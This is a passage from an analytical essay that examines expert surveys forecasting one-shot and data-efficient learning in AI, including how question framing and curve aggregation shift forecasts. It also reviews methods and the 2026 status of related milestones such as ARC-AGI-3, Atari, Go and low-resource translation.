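Only 17 people supplied years for this milestone and 15 supplied probabilities, so luck could explain a good part of the gap, but not the pattern across the survey. AI Impacts found that asking for probabilities at fixed years produced later dates for every occupation and most of the tasks. The median answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 40 years, but people asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues saw the same effect in 2023 among 1,714 respondents to that question. Those who supplied probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, and those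 who supplied years put it 17 years away.

Zhang and colleagues also found the effect for human-level AI in 2019, but they overstated its size. They reported that supplying years made forecasts 57% shorter. Their model has a coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, and e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible cause is that people take hints from the numbers on the form. A respondent with no firm view who sees boxes for 10, 20 and 50 years may put a low number in the first, a medium one in the second and a high one in the third. The 2019 survey happens to be a rough test of this, because Zhang and colleagues changed the boxes to 1, 5 and 10 years, which made 10 years the longest period on the form instead of the shortest.

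| Milestone | Median years to a 50% chance, 2016 and 2019 | Median chance within ten years, 2016 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot learning | 8, then 10 | 25%, then 60% |
| Sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5, then 5 | 50%, then 98% |
| Phone banking as good as a human operator's | 6, then 8 | 40%, then 90% |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 5.5, then 10 | 55%, then 80% |

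In each row, the people who gave years became more pessimistic, as expected from the harder wording, while those who gave probabilities became much more optimistic. The groups split this way on six of the 18 milestones in both surveys. This isn't proof, because the groups were small and most of the people were new. But a real change of opinion would have moved both groups in the same direction, while the new boxes would have moved only one.

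Grace and colleagues average the two answers, since no one knows which framing produces more accurate forecasts. That is reasonable for a headline, but the gap between the answers also indicates how firmly the researchers held their views, so "2024 to 2033" describes the 2016 answers better than any year in between. A reader comparing two surveys should use answers to the same framing, with the same numbers on the form. If a plan would work in 2024 but fail in 2033, these answers are too imprecise to decide whether to adopt it.

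The estimates from the two framings can also be compared with IBM's forecast of small data, which included no probability. Less than a year earlier, machine-learning researchers who considered a specific version of the idea put its chance within ten years at between 25% and 57%. This suggests that the field thought one-shot learning within a decade was quite possible, but too uncertain to announce as a coming development.

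### When a different wording asks a different question

In the same surveys, asking about tasks or occupations changed the forecasts much more than asking for years or probabilities did. The organisers asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be much later. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

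It isn't clear why experts gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought difficulties to mind. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

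In 2025, LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. Members were therefore forecasting a future vote, and their average answer for a scenario is easy to misread as the probability that it will happen.

Suppose two panel members both answer 25% for rapid progress. One expects the evidence in 2030 to be ambiguous, so that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens and there is almost no chance that most members will. The other sees a 25% chance of progress so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and expects nobody to choose it otherwise. Their answers are identical, but their probabilities for a rapid scenario are near zero and 25%. Later analysis can't recover those probabilities from the answers, whereas the ESPAI organisers could at least see their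 framing effect because they had asked both ways.

### How three numbers become a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three points for a milestone, such as a 10% chance by year 4, 50% by year 8 and 90% by year 20. Some respondents supply the years and others supply the probabilities. To combine their answers, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, which gives a probability for every year, and then merge the curves.

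The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. It starts at zero, rises, and levels off at 100%. Two numbers control it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* in years, and the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t ÷ θ

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. A larger *θ* stretches the whole curve over more years. A larger *k* delays the rise and makes it steeper for its length. A computer tries values of *k* and *θ* until it minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

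A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points of a forecast exactly, but usually not three. Treated as one person's forecast, the median answers for one-shot learning are a 10% chance within 4.5 years, 50% within 8 years and 90% within 20 years. The best-fitting gamma curve has probabilities of roughly 14%, 47% and 98% at those times. It is close at the first two points, but it reduces the chance of waiting more than 20 years from 10% to about 2%.

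Adamczewski found much worse cases in the 2023 data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve had 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet replacing the gamma curve with curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast. Fitting also assumes that everyone thinks the event will happen eventually, though some respondents may not. This assumption affects the far end of the curve more than the 50% date.

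The method of combining the experts' answers matters more. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, then found the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the same procedure for the later survey. For one-shot learning, the 2016 result was 9.4 years, or late 2025.

Combining 8 years with 17 gives 9.4, which is closer to 8 than to 17, because an average gives weight to people far from the middle. Among those who supplied probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 25%, but a few very confident people raised the mean to 42%, which moves the combined curve earlier.

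Zhang and colleagues merged the curves differently. They took the median of everyone's *k* and, separately, the median of everyone's *θ*, and drew one curve from the pair. They chose this partly because a few extreme respondents can't drag it far, and they cite evidence that it forecasts better. But the median *k* and the median *θ* may come from different people, and then the curve can be unlike anyone's opinion. Here is an invented example with three respondents:

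| | Shape *k* | Scale *θ* (years) | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Respondent B | 4 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Respondent C | 5 | 4 | 18.7 |
| Average of the three curves | | | about 10 |
| Median parameters | 4 | 4 | 14.7 |

Two of the three people expect the event in about seven years, and the median-parameters curve puts it at nearly fifteen.

Something similar may have happened with real answers. One milestone in the 2016 survey was beating professional game testers at every Atari game. By averaging, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 8.8 years away, in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues used median parameters on the same survey and put it in late 2033. For writing a bestselling novel, averaging gives 2049 and median parameters give 2059. The choice of method moved the date for human-level AI by only about three years, so one can't tell in advance how much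 it will matter.

The choice of method also affects how certain the experts appear. Adamczewski compared averaging with taking the median probability at each year, and found that the median starts lower and overtakes the average later, so its curve is steeper. Extreme answers keep the averaged curve away from 0% and 100%. In an extreme case, the 2023 forecast for automating every occupation, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski is very unsure which method is better, and advises against reducing any of these forecasts to the year of a 50% chance. The people who supplied years for one-shot learning gave it a 10% chance by about the end of 2020 and a 90% chance by 2036, so they didn't expect 2024, the middle of that range, to be exactly right.

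### Other ways of learning from little data

Five other milestones from 2016 also concern how much a system can learn from limited experience:

- **Unfamiliar objects:** sort pictures of unseen objects into the right classes, after training on labelled pictures of completely different classes.
- **Atari in 20 minutes:** beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. An early system had needed hundreds of hours.
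- **Go from a human's number of games:** beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played.
- **A random computer game:** play it about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes. The system may train on other games first.
- **Translation from one text:** translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document in both languages.

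The table adds one-shot learning for comparison. The third column shows the straight-line calculation applied to the answers of people who supplied years. The last column comes from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander compared the 2016 survey with its 2022 repeat. Alexander's dates for the 2016 survey match the medians of the people who supplied years.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within ten years, worked out from the years | Chance within ten years, asked directly | 50% date in 2016 and 2022 |
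|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | Over 90% | 50% | 2020, then 2025 |
| Atari in 20 minutes | 5 | 90% | 40% | 2021, then 2027 |
| One-shot learning | 8 | 57% | 25% | 2024, then 2027 |
| Go from a human's number of games | 8.5 | 55% | 10% | 2024, then 2032 |
| A random computer game | 10 | 50% | 25% | 2026, then 2032 |
| Translation from one text | 20 | 10% | 20% | 2036, then 2032 |

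Go is the only one of the six milestones that plainly limits all of the system's training. The organisers noted that AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. The milestone therefore requires a 2,000-fold reduction in games played. One-shot learning, unfamiliar objects and the random game allow any amount of practice on other material.

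The people who supplied years didn't treat that as a large difference, and put Go only half a year after one-shot learning. The people who supplied probabilities thought it much less likely. Averaging the curves puts Go 17.6 years away, compared with 16.6 for translation, 12.4 for the random game and 6.6 for Atari in 20 minutes. The Go forecasts bear most directly on whether researchers expected AI to need less data in total, rather than fewer examples of each new thing, but the two groups were far apart on them.

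### A date that moved from 2024 to 2027

The one-shot question appeared in four surveys. In 2019, 19 people gave years, with medians of 4, 10 and 25, and 21 people gave probabilities, with medians of 5%, 28% and 60% for 1, 5 and 10 years. Zhang and colleagues published a separate table of answers from the people they recontacted from 2016. Only three of those people gave years for one-shot learning, and they put a 50% chance at 10, 10 and 20 years. The median happens to match the main sample's, so quoting the wrong table still gives the right number, but a median of three answers could easily have been very different.

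| Survey and group | What had to happen | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, supplied years | Feasible | 2024 |
| 2016, supplied probabilities | Feasible | About 2033 |
| 2016, averaged curves | Feasible | Late 2025 |
| 2019, supplied years | Achieved and public | 2029 |
| 2019, supplied probabilities | Achieved and public | About 2028 |
| 2022, median | Feasible | 2027 |
| 2023, averaged curves | Feasible | By 2033 |

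The last row is only an upper limit, because in 2023 Grace and colleagues listed the tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, and one-shot learning was not among them. After trimming the extreme answers, they found that the average was 1.2 years sooner than in 2022, but the plausible range for the change ran from 4.65 years sooner to 2.25 years later. The date may have stopped moving later by 2023, or the change may be noise.

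The 2019 dates shouldn't count as part of a trend, since Zhang and colleagues asked about a later event. That leaves the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the six years between them, the forecast date moved three years later, from 2024 to 2027.

Alexander suspects that people who have no real model of a problem may pick a number of years that sounds right, such as "hard but not impossible, so about six years", and give the same number whenever someone asks. Platt's Law, a joke among observers of AI forecasting, holds that transformative AI is always about 30 years away. Across all 32 milestones, the median slip was three years over a six-year period. Alexander concludes that the experts were about halfway between forecasters who keep to a date and forecasters who always name the same number of years.

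I think this comparison is too hard on the experts, at least for one-shot learning. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster's date moves later if the event doesn't happen. Suppose someone in 2016 held the median view, which was a 10% chance by 4.5 years, 50% by 8 and 90% by 20. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a 27% chance within the first six years. If by mid-2022 they believe one-shot learning still isn't feasible, they rule out that 27% and spread their forecast over the remaining 73%. Their new median date is when the old curve reaches 27% plus half of 73%, or about 64%, which is 12 years after the first survey, in 2028. With the gamma curve from earlier instead of straight lines, it is 2026.

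So a forecaster who learned only that the milestone had not yet been reached should have moved the date from 2024 to somewhere between 2026 and 2028. The 2022 respondents said 2027. If they had repeated the earlier eight-year wait out of habit, they would have said 2030. Neither bad habits nor discouraging research results are needed to explain the later date.

The dates for other milestones do suggest that respondents habitually answered from a general sense of difficulty rather than knowledge of the specific problem. AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and the judges in Alexander's account agreed that this met the poker milestone, yet the 2022 respondents put it in 2027. They put the sorting of unfamiliar objects in 2025, although by Alexander's grading AI had managed it in 2021. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done and so imagined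 a harder task, but they would still not have been drawing on knowledge of the specific problem.

The numbers also look like rough guesses. In 2016, the median for 15 of the 32 milestones was exactly ten years. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including one-shot learning, folding laundry, assembling Lego and the poker tournament. Researchers who had studied each problem would be unlikely to give the same date for all four. But the typical answer had halved from ten years to five, and the date for translating from one text had moved forward by four years. Neither would have happened if respondents always gave the same number of years. They seem to have noticed that the field was speeding up, without having a separate view on most of its problems.

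This makes "2027" a weak forecast of one-shot learning in particular. It is closer to a general opinion in 2022 that moderately hard AI problems would take about five more years.

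## Testing whether AI can learn a new thing from one example

One picture of a platypus shows a single animal from one side in one light. To learn from it what platypuses look like, a system must already be able to ignore the lighting and use the shape of the bill. One-shot learning methods differ mainly in where that ability comes from.

### Comparing features

In the factory example, a network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the program looked for the closest stored list. Suppose the lists have three numbers, and that one photo of a platypus gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) and one of an otter gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.6). A new photo gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.6). The distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

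- to the platypus: √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17
- to the otter: √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) ≈ 0.71

The program therefore answers "platypus". Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning a person could name.

Most nature photos contain neither animal. A beaver at (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) is 0.57 from the platypus and 0.30 from the otter, so the program would label it an otter. An engineer can set the program to answer "neither" when a photo is more than some distance, such as 0.25, from both. But one example doesn't show how much platypuses vary, and a young one might be 0.4 away. Five examples would show some of that variation, which is one reason five are so much more useful than one.

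The numbers have to come from a trained network because raw pixels don't work for this. Two photos of the same platypus, one against dark water and one against a pale riverbank, differ in almost every pixel. During training, the network sees pairs of pictures, and its weights are adjusted so that the lists of numbers move closer together for pictures of the same kind and further apart for pictures of different kinds. Koch's Siamese network of 2015 worked this way, and AI Impacts cited it in the 2016 question about one-shot learning.

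### Practising on small tasks

Developers can also train a network on the test itself. The training program picks five classes at random, gives the network one picture of each, has it classify more pictures, and adjusts the weights to improve the answers. Then it repeats this with five other classes. After many thousands of rounds, the network becomes good at using a single example, whatever the class. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

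Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, which appeared in the same month as IBM's report, used such rehearsal to find good starting weights. If θ stands for the starting weights, one step of training on a new task changes them to

θ′ = θ − α × ∇L(θ)

where L is the error on the task's few examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The method looks for the θ that makes the error *after* the step as small as possible, averaged over many tasks. Take a network with a single weight, and two tasks whose best values for it are 4 and 6. Suppose that one step covers half the distance to the best value. From a start at 0, the weight reaches 2 on the first task and 3 on the second, still 2 and 3 short. From a start at 5, it reaches 4.5 and 5.5, and is only 0.5 off on either.

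In a common test, a network sees one photograph from each of five unfamiliar classes, then has to sort new photographs into those classes. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In 2017, Finn and colleagues' network was right just under 49% of the time. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported about 95% on the same test. Most of the improvement came from pretraining a larger network on a large collection of unlabelled photographs.

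### A character as a small program

The experiment that most shaped expectations at the time of the forecasts used handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) had 20 people draw each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and called the collection Omniglot. Their system treats a character as a short program for drawing it, which specifies the number of strokes, the shape of each and where each begins relative to the others. The system learned which strokes and joins are common from 30 of the alphabets, for which it had both the pen movements and the finished images.

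When the system sees one new character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it and ranks them by Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(program) × P(image | program)

The first factor on the right is higher for strokes that people often make, and the second is higher for strokes that fit the ink. In an invented example, drawing a "T" as two long strokes has a prior probability of 0.02 and a fit of 0.5, for a product of 0.01. Four short strokes fit slightly better, at 0.6, but their prior is 0.0001, so the product is only 0.00006 and the system ranks the two long strokes higher. It then scores a second image by how likely the same program would be to produce it in another person's handwriting.

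In the main test, a person or system saw one character and had to find the same one among 20 that someone else had drawn from the same alphabet.

| Who chose | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 95% |
| Ordinary deep network | 13.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Stroke programs | 3.3% |

The system could also draw new versions of a character it had seen once. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

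This gave forecasters a good reason to expect AI to need fewer examples, and it suggested building in more structure to get there. But the structure was hard to extend, because the researchers knew that people make characters from pen strokes, and nobody could write down equivalent rules for platypuses.

Omniglot also undermines the loose criterion for the first of the three statements, which asked for 90% accuracy among five new categories. Lake and colleagues published an error rate of 3.3% among 20 characters, a harder test, 15 months before IBM's report, so forecasters deserve no credit for predicting that AI would meet the criterion. It is still useful if it covers only photographs, where the best systems were far below 90% in March 2017 and passed it within about five years.

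### Learning from the prompt

In 2020 the field turned towards more data and less built-in structure. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Without changing the weights, they gave it tasks with no example in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

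| Task | No example | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

One example nearly doubled GPT-3's score on addition but hardly helped it with trivia. An example can show what kind of answer is wanted without supplying the facts for a different question. On a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples of each. An older model trained on the full data for every task scored 69.0, and the best model trained that way scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

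Nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in this way. It probably gained the ability because ordinary text is full of small tasks, such as glossaries, lists of names and worked exercises. To predict the next entry well, a model has to work out the pattern from the earlier entries, so pretraining is also meta-learning on a wide variety of tasks.

The examples in a prompt may teach a model less than they appear to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell on many classification tasks. If wrong answers work almost as well as right ones, the examples mostly indicate which familiar task to do. But that can't fully explain success with an invented rule, which no model has encountered before.

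GPT-3's scores are also out of date. Current systems learn from the prompt, reason about what they find and keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn an unknown game by trying a few actions at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, without training any weights on the test games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Lake and colleagues did something similar with characters, but now a pretrained model proposes the programs and nobody has to specify the strokes.

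### Where the six milestones stand

The table gives the status of the 2016 milestones that concern learning from little experience. The survey asked only whether a task was feasible, so a missing result doesn't prove that a milestone is out of reach.

| Milestone | Status, December 2026 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | Met by 2021 | Alexander's grading, described earlier |
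| Recognise an object from one picture | Probably feasible, not demonstrated | Needs a comparison with people on objects newer than the training data |
| Play an unfamiliar game after ten minutes | Met for turn-based puzzle games, open for fast ones | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Open | The usual test allows about two hours |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | Not met | The best-known systems used millions of games |
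| Translate from a single text | Open | Models came close on an easier version in 2024 |

### One picture of a new object

A fair test would use a newly released product rather than the platypus in the survey's example, because any large model of 2026 has trained on many pictures of platypuses. The system and a group of people would each see one photograph of the product and then look for it in a few hundred street and household scenes, most of which don't contain it.

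The parts for such a system exist. Feature comparison works well on photographs, and a user can put a picture of an unknown object into a current model's prompt and ask about others. But it is doubtful whether the models see well enough. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average dropped to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

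But these figures don't show that the models are worse than people. Four people answered each of the 136 original questions that the final test was built from, and individuals working alone were right 90.8% of the time. All their wrong answers came from their own mistakes, such as miscounting, and not from faulty questions. Each person answered only once, so their consistency is unknown. The choice of questions also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kelly and colleagues started with questions that some model had got wrong and dropped the one-fifth that fewer than three of the four people could solve.

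*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on abilities from reading text in pictures to following moving objects, also found that models consistently struggle with things that people see easily. Neither test involves learning a new object, but both are relevant because a system that misjudges what is in a cluttered scene will miss the new object, even if it has learned that object well.

The milestone requires the accuracy of a typical person, who also makes mistakes. A leading laboratory would probably succeed within a year of work, which would be enough to meet the survey's definition. A machine that has to catch a rare defect on every shift needs to be consistent, and the 86% figure casts doubt on that consistency.

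### An unfamiliar game

The best evidence on playing an unfamiliar game comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, introduced 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects persisting, moving and bouncing. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

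The foundation tested the games on more than 450 members of the public, who could attempt each game once. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, close to the survey's ten minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the system needed *a*, the system scores

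(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

and zero if it doesn't finish the level. With a baseline of 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a system that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. The final figure is the average over all games, with each game limited to 100%.

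A system can therefore score 60% in very different ways. It could finish every level with about 29% more actions than the baseline, or match the baseline on the levels it finishes but fail levels worth 40% of the weight.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. Part of that rise came from a change in the "harness", the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses it when it gets too long.

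| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last two models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in the standard harness. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW did too, and corrected its coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

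It is debatable which harness gives the better comparison with people. The foundation distrusts special harnesses because engineers can write a strategy for a game into them. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The provider adapter contains no such strategy. It stops the model from losing its reasoning after each move, which was the point of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Human players in the test centre didn't forget their reasoning between key presses either, so the adapter scores are fairer for this milestone. They also suggest that losing this reasoning was a large part of the difficulty. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the standard harness.

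The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists people's attempts at the 25 public games. In total, they finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished one game, while all ten who tried another finished it. The private games, on which the models' official scores depend, are harder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which is clearly better than "about as well as a human novice".

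In other respects the comparison favours the machine. The score counts only actions, so a model can take any amount of time to think between moves. Astra's run in the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid each person about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each one solved, which comes to less than $20 a game. The survey's milestone limits only the playing time, so the cost doesn't affect the verdict, though it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the ability.

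Models and people may also get similar scores while learning in different ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on how to test reasoning, cautions that models and people can take similar paths without having formed the same concepts. It treats such comparisons as evidence about behaviour, and the milestone concerns only behaviour.

The larger gap is between these games and "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones". In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player does. Many commercial games need quick reactions and have detailed three-dimensional scenes, so weak perception and slow thinking would both hurt a model's performance. A model that spends a minute on each move would lose a racing game even if it had worked out the controls. So the milestone is met for turn-based games, but results on those games don't show whether it is met for others.

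### Twenty minutes of Atari and 50,000 games of Go

Researchers usually test fast learning on Atari by letting an AI play each of 26 games for about two hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues were the first to get a median score above that of a professional game tester who had practised for about as long.

Two hours is six times what the milestone allows, and the 26 games are fewer than half of the usual full set of 57. However, the milestone only requires beating a novice, who is a weaker opponent than a professional tester. It is quite possible that a current system would pass at 20 minutes, but results at two hours can't show whether it would.

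Using a large pretrained model would raise a different problem, because the milestone forbids game-specific knowledge and the training data for these models includes decades of guides to *Pac-Man* and *Space Invaders*. The restriction was easy to follow in 2016, when systems were trained from scratch.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. After 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That was about 98 times the 50,000 games the milestone allows, though the original AlphaGo had probably played about 20 times more games than AlphaGo Zero. KataGo, a strong program from 2019, needed far less computing power but still used about four million games.

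Lack of interest may be the main reason this milestone remains unmet. A game of self-play takes only computing time, and a laboratory that wants a stronger program can generate another million games. Researchers have much better reasons to make AI learn from fewer trials in robotics and medicine, where each trial is slow or risky. The unmet milestone is therefore weak evidence about what a determined laboratory could do.

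### A language from one book

In the translation milestone, a system can use a single document written in both languages. The survey's organisers added that every word of the new text would appear in that document.

The closest well-known test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang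 about as well as that person.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) then examined which parts of the book had helped. Almost all of the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This makes the milestone look more achievable, because a single document in two languages consists entirely of translated sentences.

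But the Kalamang test is easier in two ways. The model gets a word list, so it doesn't have to work out what each word means, and it is compared with one learner, who is easier to match than a team of experts. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of 2024 and might well pass the harder version. We won't know whether the milestone has been met until someone tests a model on one text in a language missing from its training data and compares the result with the work of real linguists.

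### The dispute over prior training

Some researchers think that a model that has seen billions of images can't be said to learn anything from one example. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, applies this view to the foundation's first puzzle set, in which the solver has to find each puzzle's rule from a handful of before-and-after grids. To judge data efficiency on these puzzles, Vakde would "ignore LLMs and approaches that use tons of synthetic data". Vakde's small network trains from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It solves 44% of one public set. The leading language models score 98.5% on the foundation's version.

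Both kinds of system get the same few examples of each puzzle, so the gap between 44% and 98.5% must come from something else. Prior training probably accounts for most of it, along with size and computing power. Vakde's side takes this to mean that the large models already have most of the answer before they see the examples. *ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence for this suspicion. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the foundation's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

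But the survey allowed prior training on other objects and other games, and people have prior experience too. A fair comparison for a machine with no prior training would be a newborn baby, who would also fail.

The reply is right that the wording allows practice, but only on *other* objects, so a model that has already seen a thousand platypuses doesn't qualify. The 95% that Hu and colleagues reached on photographs has this flaw, because the network had already seen unlabelled pictures of the test classes in pretraining. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, since its private games did not exist before the foundation made them.

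A laboratory can generate millions of imitation puzzles and train a model on them until any new puzzle resembles one it has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two sets. For ARC-AGI-3, it tried to measure how new each game was by comparing it with the others. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution takes 300 lines, the games are probably too similar if a joint program takes 300 lines or fewer. But this test only compares the games with one another, and nobody outside the laboratories can run the same check against a model's training data.

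The first statement is about "a trained system", so those who accept prior training have the better case, provided that the new thing really is new. Vakde's objection is about the total amount of experience behind the result, which matters for a different question, whether AI needs less data.

Neither side addresses retention. Frieder's agents save their notes in files that outlast a single prompt, and a company could keep such files for as long as it liked. Notes work well for rules that fit into a few lines, but they help less with a skill that is hard to put into words, such as telling a forged signature from a hurried one. To learn that kind of skill, a system would have to store the example itself or change its weights. The strict criterion requires lasting learning in ordinary use, so a near-perfect score on puzzle games, at $340 a game and with nothing carried over to the next customer,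 still falls well short of it.

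## Testing whether AI needs less data to train

Two forecasts for company managers repeated IBM's move from big data to small data and gave it a deadline. Wilson, Daugherty and Davenport, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, expected businesses to depend less on big data within five years. Gartner (2021), a research and advisory firm, predicted that 70% of organisations would shift their focus "from big to small and wide data" by 2025.

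Nobody can score either forecast as written. Gartner at least gave a percentage, but outsiders can't observe a shift of focus, and Gartner doesn't seem to have published its own count. Its definitions also make the prediction very hard to prove wrong. "Wide data" means combining a variety of sources, including large ones, and "small data" covers self-supervised learning, in which the training answers come from the data itself. That includes next-word prediction, so even the largest language models count as uses of small data. A company that dropped its own machine-learning project in 2023 and subscribed to a chatbot trained on trillions of words would have counted toward Gartner's percentage.

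Leading researchers had the same expectation. According to Axios' *More data, more problems* (2019), their mantra was that big data had brought AI this far and small data would take it the rest of the way. The article followed a Stanford panel that included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google. It called transfer learning "long-sought but still out-of-reach".

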